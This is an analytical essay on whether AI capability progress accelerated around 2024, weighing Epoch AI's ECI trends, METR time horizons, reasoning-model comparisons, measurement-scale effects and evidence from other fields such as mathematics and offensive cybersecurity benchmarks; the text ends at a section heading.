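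In September 2026, Epoch AI published ECI trends of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. Both trends are based on few models. The reasoning trend uses 13 record holders, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), and the non-reasoning trend uses ten, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025).

Epoch AI sorted the models mostly by date. It counted every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model and the rest as non-reasoning, except for seven earlier models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which it also counted as reasoning models. This rule makes GPT-4.1 a reasoning model, although OpenAI sold it as a non-reasoning one. It also makes the Instruct version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B a reasoning model, although Alibaba released a separate Thinking version alongside it.

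These misclassifications do not affect the reasoning line, because all 13 record holders on it are reasoning models. But under the rule, the non-reasoning line ends in February 2025, so the two lines overlap for less than six months. Most of the comparison is between non-reasoning models from 2023 and 2024 and reasoning models from 2025 and 2026. Anything else that sped up progress in 2025, such as better data or larger computing budgets, would therefore look like an effect of reasoning models.

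The slope of 6 points a year also depends on one model. The table lists the non-reasoning record holders in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 132.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 134.3 |
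| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | 135.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (new version) | February 2025 | 135.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |

The non-reasoning frontier rose by 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus and by 11.1 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. A straight line through all ten non-reasoning models averages the two years and rises by 6.4 points a year. Without GPT-4, it rises by 10.8 points a year. The reasoning line rises by 14.2 points a year, which is 2.2 times the slope with GPT-4 included but only 1.3 times the slope without it.

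Non-reasoning models had therefore sped up too, starting before September 2024. At the end of February 2025, the best model overall was o1, with 142.7 points, 16 more than Claude 3 Opus had scored a year earlier. The best score among non-reasoning models had risen by 11 points over the same period. About two-thirds of that year's rise would therefore have happened without reasoning models, provided that they did not help improve the other models.

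The pace of about 11 points a year also seems to have continued after GPT-4.5. Two later models without long reasoning would have extended the line if the sorting rule had allowed it. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 140.6 points in July 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.8 in September. The rise from GPT-4.5 to Qwen3-Max matches the earlier pace, but Qwen3-Max's score is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

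This doesn't prove that non-reasoning methods themselves began to improve faster in early 2024. GPT-4 led for so long that the frontier didn't show the progress of developers who were still catching up. Anthropic's models gained 11 points a year from Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude 3 Opus, and 12 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2023 scores have wide error ranges, but on the central estimates Anthropic hardly sped up while the frontier went from almost flat to steep.

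Meta's progress was similar. Without any reasoning models, its best score rose from 109.7 points in February 2023 to 129.0 in July 2024, or nearly 14 points a year. Catching up is easier than leading, and Meta's later model was also much larger. Even so, the end of GPT-4's lead probably explains a good deal of the speed-up among non-reasoning models in 2024.

METR's horizons are somewhat stronger evidence that reasoning models account for the faster trend. On the older set of tasks, the best non-reasoning model's horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 29.6 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling every 239 days. From o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 22 to 289 minutes, doubling every 118 days. The analyst who found the April 2024 bend also fitted separate lines to METR's models with and without a chain of thought, this time including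 models that set no record. The analyst took the result as good evidence that the chain of thought was responsible, but noted that developers may have begun spending much more on reinforcement learning at the same time. Like the ECI lines, this comparison is between an earlier period and a later one.

### Close relatives with and without reasoning

A fairer comparison is between models that the same developer released at about the same time. Several companies released a reasoning model alongside or soon after a closely similar ordinary model. GPT-4o, for example, is the likely predecessor of OpenAI's first reasoning models. The scores again come from Epoch AI's data.

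| Ordinary model | Reasoning model | Difference in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1-preview (September 2024) | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 5.5 |

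In four of the five pairs, the reasoning model leads by five to seven points, or close to half a year of progress at the reasoning frontier's pace. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning training raises scores. But the lead was no larger in 2025 than in 2024. If reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and ordinary models by 6, the lead should have grown by several points between the first pair and the last two. The pattern looks more like a jump of about six points, with both kinds of model improving at similar rates before and after it.

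Five pairs from five developers cannot establish that, especially because the error range of a single score is often wider than the changes in question. The later pairs also come from Chinese companies that were behind the frontier. OpenAI's newest reasoning models might have gained more from the method than Alibaba's did.

The advantage was also smaller on METR's tasks. DeepSeek-V3 had a time horizon of 18 minutes and DeepSeek-R1 had one of 27, a gain of about half a doubling. Their difference on the ECI would correspond to 1.3 doublings, at five points per doubling. METR's intervals are 9 to 34 minutes for V3 and 13 to 51 for R1, so the gain could be much larger or absent.

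Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses the same kind of advantage in computing power. The method has three steps:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of ordinary models from one developer, as a function of the computation used to train them.
2. Read off how much training computation an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score.
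3. Divide that amount by what the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart actually used.

Epoch AI estimated that o1's improvement over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training computation. Estimates for other pairs of models and for two mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10, although the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training computation than their counterparts. Epoch AI considers the individual figures highly uncertain, partly because it had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from.

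A one-time tenfold gain produces a jump, but developers would have to keep finding such gains to make the trend permanently steeper. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord points out that reinforcement learning started as such a small share of training that developers could increase it by a factor of 10 or 100 before total training computation doubled. Reasoning training could therefore plausibly steepen the trend as well as produce a jump, at least until it becomes a large part of the cost.

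### Answers without a chain of thought

If chain of thought speeds up progress, models that have to answer without it should improve more slowly. Greenblatt, in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, tested this by having models answer easy mathematics problems immediately, with no written working. Using METR's method, Greenblatt calculated a 50% time horizon of about three and a half minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and found that these horizons had doubled roughly every nine months. The human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.5, not measurements, so the trend is more informative than the horizon lengths themselves.

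*Think Fast* (June 2026), which also measures models that answer without a chain of thought, estimates a longer doubling time for the horizon, 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691.

The interval includes METR's long-run doubling time of 197 days, so immediate answers may have improved as fast as the old trend. It excludes the shorter doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Whatever made METR's recent trend steeper has therefore had less effect on what models can do without writing anything down, which fits an explanation based on written reasoning.

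The gap between the trends does not measure how much reasoning training contributed. Ordinary models also work through problems in writing, and an agent on METR's tasks writes commands and reads the results over many steps. GPT-4 had these aids in METR's tests and would have lost them in a test of immediate answers. The horizon may also grow at different rates on the mathematics problems and METR's software tasks, even under identical conditions. Finally, developers have trained recent models to think before answering, so preventing this may handicap them more than it handicaps older models.

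### More computation per answer

Reasoning models use more computation than ordinary ones because they write far more text, and some of their advantage may come from this extra computation rather than from greater skill. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet helps separate the two because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. With thinking off, it was already better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning thinking on helped about as much again, so training and longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally.

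But the version without extended thinking still wrote two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training could come from longer answers. To correct for this, Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on each benchmark against the length of its output and drew a line through the points. The gain from training alone is the height of the line above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at the same output length. The rest of the improvement comes from longer output. The gains below are in percentage points.

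| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest outputs on the MATH problems were about 30 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The analysis covers only one pair of models, and its straight-line fit must fail at some point because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. When Ord used S-shaped curves instead, the mock AIME gain from training changed somewhat but was still much smaller than the gain from longer outputs.

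Training and length worked together, however, so the split does not make length an independent cause. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not necessarily have gained 28 points on MATH by writing 30 times as much. The figures mainly show whether the developer pays for the improvement once or the user pays for it with every answer.

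Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that most recent progress probably came at a roughly constant computation cost relative to human labor. If a model's horizon grows from one hour to two and its computation per task doubles, its cost relative to a human worker stays the same, because a person also needs twice as long for a job twice the size. Under this argument, extra computation explains progress only if its cost rises as a share of what a person would cost. The author suspects that this happened in some cases during 2025, such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

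The argument is a hypothesis, since the author illustrated it with invented data. A reader proposed testing it by checking whether the cost of completing tasks doubles faster than the time horizon. If it does, a growing part of the progress comes from spending more on computation.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to because they concern different periods. Ord's result concerns the jump from ordinary to reasoning models in late 2024 and early 2025. Ord compared two models on the same questions, so differences in task size could not explain the longer output. Redwood Research's argument concerns the growth of time horizons afterwards, when the tasks became longer. Extra computation per answer could account for much of the jump but little of the later growth. It cannot explain why ordinary models improved in the spring and summer of 2024.

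### Reinforcement learning and better data before o1

One possible explanation for the faster trend in those months is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. A developer can train a model this way without teaching it to produce a long chain of thought. Several readers of the METR analysis preferred this explanation and pointed to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering for a model of June 2024. They also noted that researchers had published GRPO, an efficient method for such training, earlier that year. Reinforcement learning from human ratings fits the dates poorly, because OpenAI had used it in InstructGPT by early 2022.

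METR's older tasks support the impression of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Epoch AI's copy of the data, it has a horizon of 18.7 minutes, more than twice the previous record of 8.6. Three months later, o1-preview, the first public reasoning model, raised the record only to 22.2 minutes, and in October a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 29.6. On these tasks, o1-preview was only slightly ahead of the best ordinary model, whereas it was far ahead on the ECI.

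Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not need a new training method to reach its time horizon, though. The horizon doubled about every 196 days between the previous record, in November 2023, and October 2024, which matches METR's long-run rate. The June model looks like a leap because the record had not risen for seven months. Developers have also kept their use of reinforcement learning before o1 mostly private, so this explanation rests on timing and on the strength of one company's models in one field.

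Better training data is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is even more contested. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had trained a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it unreleased. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic significantly improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet by using Opus to write training data for it and judge its answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement quoted in Epoch AI's data notes, writing that no larger or more expensive model was used in training Sonnet.

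A better-documented case involves DeepSeek. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from December 2024, was trained partly on outputs from an early, unreleased version of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek had built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5. Reasoning training had therefore improved a non-reasoning model a month before the public could use R1. Where developers do this, reasoning models raise the trend line for non-reasoning models, so the difference between the two lines understates the contribution of reasoning training. It also weakens the argument from dates, because a method can start to raise scores before its first public release. There is no comparable evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had done the same by April 2024.

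## How the measuring scale affects the answer

All these comparisons assume that equal steps on a scale stand for equal amounts of progress. On METR's chart, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is as tall as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. If the first rise is much easier for an AI, steady improvement will look like a speed-up while models pass through that range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that the first rise is much easier. The best models went from 3 to 30 minutes in 2023 and 2024.

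### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula makes the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time a task's length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide how much harder each doubling makes a task:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI's ability, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is a slope that all the AIs share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. If f is a straight line, this is a version of METR's formula. Nguyen and Fithian instead use a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, and require only that it never falls. They fitted it to METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks.

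A second version of their method gives each task its own difficulty, which can be above or below what its length predicts. It also gives less weight to repeated attempts at the same task, because they provide less information than the same number of independent attempts would. When an AI tries a task several times, the attempts all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, while a formula that treats them as independent predicts only about 60%.

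In the fitted curve, difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A 20-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for an AI than a three-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian tested the curve by dividing the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of the curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual AIs, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the improvement comes from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

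### What the flat stretch could do to a break in 2024

An AI's horizon is the task length at which difficulty matches its ability. Where difficulty barely rises with task length, a slight gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that a rise from 4 to 15 minutes may be quite a small improvement. They do not discuss a break in 2024 or dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but the timing suggests a connection, since GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and the frontier passed 30 minutes near the end of 2024.

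A rough calculation shows how much could depend on this. It assumes that METR's horizons are exactly right and that each doubling between 2 and 30 minutes adds a quarter as much difficulty as a doubling elsewhere. The quarter is illustrative and does not come from the paper. The table divides the series at two different models. The first row starts with GPT-2 and the second with GPT-4, and both end with Claude Opus 4.5.

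| Series divided at | Doublings a year before | Doublings a year after | Slope ratio | Ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The adjustment removes the speed-up in the first row and more than doubles the speed-up in the second row. It slows growth only in 2023 and 2024, when the frontier was on the flat stretch. The pace would still have changed, but around the end of 2024 instead of in the spring.

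A flat stretch can also produce only a temporary burst, so horizons should grow at the old rate again once they pass 30 minutes. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about twice as fast as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

### Ability scores that match METR's chart

The same paper contains evidence that the adjustment is mostly unnecessary. Nguyen and Fithian shifted and stretched their ability estimates, α, to best fit the logarithms of METR's horizons. The two series were then almost identical, with an R² of 0.996. The ability estimates matched METR's horizons more closely than their own improved horizons did.

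The explanation is that METR uses a straight line, which cannot follow the flat stretch. An AI's position on the line depends on its results for tasks of every length, most of which fall outside that stretch. METR's published horizons therefore behave like ability scores expressed in minutes. Testing them for a trend break is close to testing ability itself, and the adjustment in the table would correct a distortion that the horizons largely lack.

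The match leaves only 0.4% of the variation unexplained, while adding a bend to the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raised the share of variation explained by 2.5 percentage points. The difference between METR's horizons and the abilities therefore seems too small to create or hide a bend of that size. Nguyen and Fithian's improved horizons, however, should exaggerate growth in 2024 because they move quickly across the flat stretch. The paper shows both sets of estimates only as charts, without the values needed to compare slopes before and after 2024.

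### Modelling choices that change the slope

Multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend up or down but leaves the doubling time unchanged. A modelling choice changes the slope only if it affects weak and strong models differently. In March 2026, METR published a note in which Alexander Barry tests many such choices.

One of them was the fitting error that METR had corrected earlier that month. The old method penalised steep success curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of recent ones by up to 20%, which steepened the trend. The effect on the speed-up was modest. Even a 20% cut to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would lengthen the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 113 days to only about 130.

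The shape of the success curve has a larger effect. METR's logistic curve implies that a strong model almost never fails a very short task, but real models occasionally do. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve and push its 50% point towards longer tasks. Barry tested this by changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it was now credited with more successes. Reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%, and generally changed those of older models less. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and Nguyen and Fithian used this curve as their starting point.

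Errors in the task lengths also mainly affect the newest models. Some of the tasks listed as longest are there because someone overestimated their length, which makes the highest horizons too long. To estimate the effect, Barry added increasing random error to the task lengths and extended the resulting trend back to zero error. This correction made little difference to models before Claude Opus 4.5 but cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. Barry is very uncertain about the size of the correction, since adding the same amount of error again sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

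The next table shows how these choices would change the measured speed-up. It keeps GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes, and changes only the value for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column compares the later pace with the 174-day doubling time between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Days per doubling since Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Slope ratio |
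|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | 97 | 1.8 |
| Corrected for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 118 | 1.5 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 | 1.4 |
| Private tasks only, corrected | 5 h 20 min | 143 | 1.2 |

Growth is faster after Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every row, but the size of the speed-up depends on how METR measures one model near the limit of its task suite. Most of the alternatives stay within METR's confidence intervals. Barry thinks task selection matters more than any of these choices, since it can often double or halve a horizon. Dropping the one-step tasks, or the weights that stop large task families from dominating, changed horizons by less than 10%.

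### Few tasks between one and four hours

On METR's original suite, the frontier time horizon rose from about one hour to nearly five during 2025. Only 14 of the suite's 170 tasks took people between one and four hours. That range covers two doublings, so there are about seven tasks per doubling. If a model solves two extra tasks in that range, perhaps because its developer trained it on similar work, its measured horizon rises by more than a quarter of a doubling. An error of that size hardly affects a six-year trend, but it is more than a tenth of the 2.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

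METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note by Thomas Kwa that its shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. Most of these longer tasks have estimated lengths instead of human timings, and Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if the estimates are all too high or all too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

If METR's estimates for tasks of several hours were twice the true lengths, Claude Opus 4.5's measured horizon could be up to twice its true value. With an error that large, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be about 193 days instead of 113, and the 2025 speed-up would disappear. Random errors in individual estimates would affect the result much less, because many would cancel out.

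### Horizons at 50% and 80% success

The 80% horizons in the 2025 paper grew at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizons, and in 2026 METR still described the two trends as very similar. But to a reader of the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, progress on the 80% chart seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise rapidly, and then return to its earlier slope after o3. That would be a one-off rise rather than a lasting increase in pace.

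Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in Barry's note, has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes and a 50% horizon ten times as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was only four times as long as its 80% horizon. Between those two models, the 80% horizon doubled roughly every 156 days and the 50% horizon every 97.

But METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve, so they are not independent measurements. The curve has only two parameters and cannot fit short and long tasks separately. Failures on very short tasks make it shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. That brings the ratio between the two horizons back to about four, so much of the gap seems to come from the shape of the curve. The 80% chart is therefore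 weak evidence that growth returned to its old pace.

### Whether capability has a natural unit

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that AI capability has no natural unit. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but not 50% better. Benchmarks can likewise rank models without showing how far apart they are. If capability has no natural unit, it is unclear what it means to say that it grew faster.

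The ECI places all models on one scale, but this may not avoid the problem. According to Lewis, the distances between models on that scale depend on the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, and any stretching of the scale that preserves this order would fit equally well.

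The time horizon has a unit, but it measures task length rather than capability. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes after METR's correction) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would exceed all earlier progress in AI. Lewis finds it more plausible that human working time rises exponentially with task difficulty, which would make capability closer to the logarithm of the horizon. Another forum post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, recommends comparing sample outputs of two models side by side to show how much better one is.

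Lewis also suggests how a fault in the scales could have produced the break in 2024. METR's suite combines very short, one-step tasks with longer ones from HCAST, which probably separate models more sharply. If a model's reliability per step improves from 98% to 99%, its chance of success rises by one percentage point on a one-step task, but from 36% to 61% on a 50-step task. So even if models improved steadily, their scores would start to rise faster when they moved on to the longer tasks.

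Something similar could have happened to the ECI. The benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of the older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. If so, the two measures might agree because they share a flaw.

Lewis calls this explanation "far from conclusive". The newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the ECI's formula already allows for it. METR's data also count against a large effect from the join. GPT-4 had solved almost all the one-step tasks by March 2023, a year before the estimated break. Progress after that came from the longer tasks, yet horizons still grew faster after Claude 3.7 Sonnet than before it. When Kwa and colleagues left out the one-step tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019 to 2025.

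The effect of a fault in the scale would also depend on a model's score, not its release date. If the ECI made progress look slow below 129 points, developers behind the frontier should also have appeared to cross that range slowly. Meta's models crossed it at close to the frontier's later pace. This is only modest evidence against a compressed scale, because Meta was catching up.

### What a change of scale can and cannot alter

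If capability has no natural unit, any smooth rescaling that keeps the models in the same order is as valid as the original scale. Only some features of a trend depend on which scale is used. The table shows two invented series, each on its original scale and after taking square roots.

| Year | Gradual speed-up | Square root | Sharp break in year 2 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
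| 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 17 | 4.12 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

A score that rises from 1 to 4, 9, 16 and 25 in successive years gains 3, 5, 7 and 9 points. Its square root gains exactly 1 every year, so the speed-up disappears on that scale. A different rescaling could turn a steady trend into an accelerating one. Whether progress is speeding up gradually therefore depends partly on the scale.

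The second series rises by 4 points a year until year 2 and by 8 points a year afterwards. On the square-root scale, it rises by an average of 1 a year in both periods, so the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one drops from 2 to 1. But the break is still there, because the rate of increase on that scale doubles at year 2, from 0.67 a year just before to 1.33 just after.

Any smooth rescaling g with a positive slope leaves the ratio of the slopes immediately before and after the break unchanged. Rescaling multiplies each slope by g′(y), the slope of g at the score y. Since y is the same immediately before and after the break, g′(y) cancels out of the ratio. Over longer periods y changes, and the ratio changes with it. For the same reason, no smooth rescaling can turn a sudden jump in slope into steady growth.

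A rescaling could still remove a break if it had a sharp bend at exactly the score the frontier had reached on the date of the break. Removing a simultaneous break from both the ECI and METR's horizons would require such a bend in each scale. Lewis proposes that the two scales share a fault of this kind. That proposal needs evidence about the tasks themselves as well as the general point that the units are arbitrary.

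It is hard to tell which kind of speed-up the data contain. The two invented series differ by only one point, in years 1 and 3, and real scores are far less precise than that. Epoch AI's interval for the date of the ECI break covers 17 months, so the data do not establish a sharp break that would remain under every smooth rescaling. The reported slope ratio of 1.85 compares progress on the ECI over periods of 28 and 19 months, and another reasonable scale could give a larger or smaller ratio.

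## Whether other kinds of task show the same speed-up

The clearest signs of a speed-up come from programming and mathematics, though WeirdML is an exception even there. If reasoning training caused the speed-up, progress may not have accelerated on tasks that are harder to grade automatically. Testing this requires scores from well before 2024, which few fields outside software have. Most have only recent scores, which show fast progress but not whether it used to be slower.

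### Nine benchmarks from other fields

*How does time horizon vary across domains?*, published by Kwa and Cheng of METR in July 2025, estimates time horizons on nine benchmarks, ranging from science questions and competition mathematics to computer use, video and self-driving. The median doubling time was about four months, and individual doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. METR describes the trends as similar to the one in software, but with very different absolute horizons. Computer use had the shortest horizons, roughly 100 times shorter than in most other fields in the preliminary results.

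Every benchmark had some human data, but few had a measured time for every task, so Kwa and Cheng used a method that works with coarser figures. "Human time" also means something different in some fields. For video, the nearest equivalent is the length of the clip, and for self-driving it is how long a car drives before a person has to take over. Clip length is a poor guide to difficulty because a question about an hour-long video may depend on a single scene.

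A median of four months resembles METR's recent rate for software, but it can't show a change of pace unless the data go back far enough, and for computer use and video they don't. OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, came out in April 2024, the same month as Epoch AI's estimated break, and few earlier models could process screenshots or video. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, people solve about 73% of the OSWorld tasks and take a median of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems of the time solved a little over 40%.

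Self-driving improved more slowly than the other fields. It is also a poor test of reasoning models' role, because Tesla's driving software is not a language model trained to write out a chain of thought.

Data on science questions go back slightly further. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI lists Claude 2 at 35% (July 2023), Claude 3 Opus at 47% (February 2024), o1-mini at 60% (September 2024) and Grok 4 at 87% (July 2025). The questions have four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. After a correction for guessing, the odds of a right answer grew about 5-fold a year between the first two models, 4-fold between the next two, and 8-fold between the last two. That looks like a speed-up after reasoning models arrived, but four models are too few to confirm it, and an error of three points either way in Claude 2's score could put the first growth rate anywhere from 3-fold to 9-fold a year.

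### A year of Project Euler

Competition mathematics has a longer record, and Epoch AI's mathematics index does show a speed-up. A newer and even steeper trend comes from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) fitted METR's success curve to results on 50 of the puzzles. The best model's horizon rose from about five minutes in March 2025 to 4.3 hours in March 2026, with a fitted doubling time of 75 days.

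The fit uses only seven record-setting models, all from a period when reasoning models already led the field, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with. The human times are also unusual because the site records how long after publication each person submitted a correct answer, and Holmes and Schmitt averaged the five fastest. Only three or four of the 50 problems took those people longer than the strongest models' horizons, which makes the top of the trend uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 1.8 to 9.3 hours.

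A model's setup can affect its measured horizon as much as its release date does. GPT-5's horizon was 34 minutes when it answered directly and 86 minutes inside an agent that could break problems down and retry. At the fitted rate, that difference equals about 100 days of progress, although the two setups also differed in how many attempts they made.

### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is the only one of these other fields in which researchers report a slower long-run rate and a faster recent one. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) made the first estimate by applying METR's method to five benchmarks and to models from the previous five years. It found a single rate, with the horizon doubling about every five months, and put the latest horizon at six minutes. Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) acknowledges several weaknesses: each model had only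 one attempt at each task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

A larger study by Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The long-run figure is almost twice Peters's, although the two studies cover overlapping years. The choice of tasks and human completion times can therefore change the measured doubling time about as much as the reported speed-up does.

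The 9.8-month doubling time includes the recent models, so it understates the speed-up. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for the best models of February 2026, which is 8.5 doublings in seven years. If the recent rate has held since the start of 2024, about 4.4 of those doublings came after that date. The other 4.1 took almost five years, or 14 months each, so the later pace would be about 2.5 times the earlier one.

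That ratio depends heavily on GPT-2, whose horizon was 30 seconds on the cyber tasks but two seconds on METR's. If it had been two seconds on both, the cyber horizon would have doubled every seven months before 2024, and the ratio would fall to 1.3. The researchers also chose the starting date of 2024 themselves, and nobody appears to have tested these data for a break at a date estimated from the scores.

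The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also reports an acceleration in cyber tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of task models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

New progress is unlikely to explain all of that change. If both estimates started with o1-preview, they would imply about 1.8 doublings of the horizon by November 2025 and 3.6 by February 2026, or almost two doublings in three months. Much of the difference seems more likely to come from a different starting date or a change in the tasks or models.

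AISI says the trend is based on a small number of models but doesn't say how many. Leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the recent rate doesn't depend on a single model. The task lengths are less certain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more.

The number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) allowed per task also affects the slope. AISI allows 2.5 million and finds that recent models benefit most from a higher limit. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million to ten million lengthened the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex from 3.1 hours to 10.5, equivalent to ten months of progress at the study's recent rate. A fixed limit therefore probably understates recent growth, but a rising one would mix the effect of better models with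 that of more computation.

Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above AISI's trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the index's trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 three months ahead. That trend starts in early 2025, so these figures can help show whether progress sped up again in 2026, but not what happened in 2024.

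Even a firmly established trend break in cybersecurity would not show whether progress sped up on tasks that a computer can't check. Most of the cybersecurity tasks also have results that a computer can check, such as whether the model found a piece of hidden text.

### Office work graded by people

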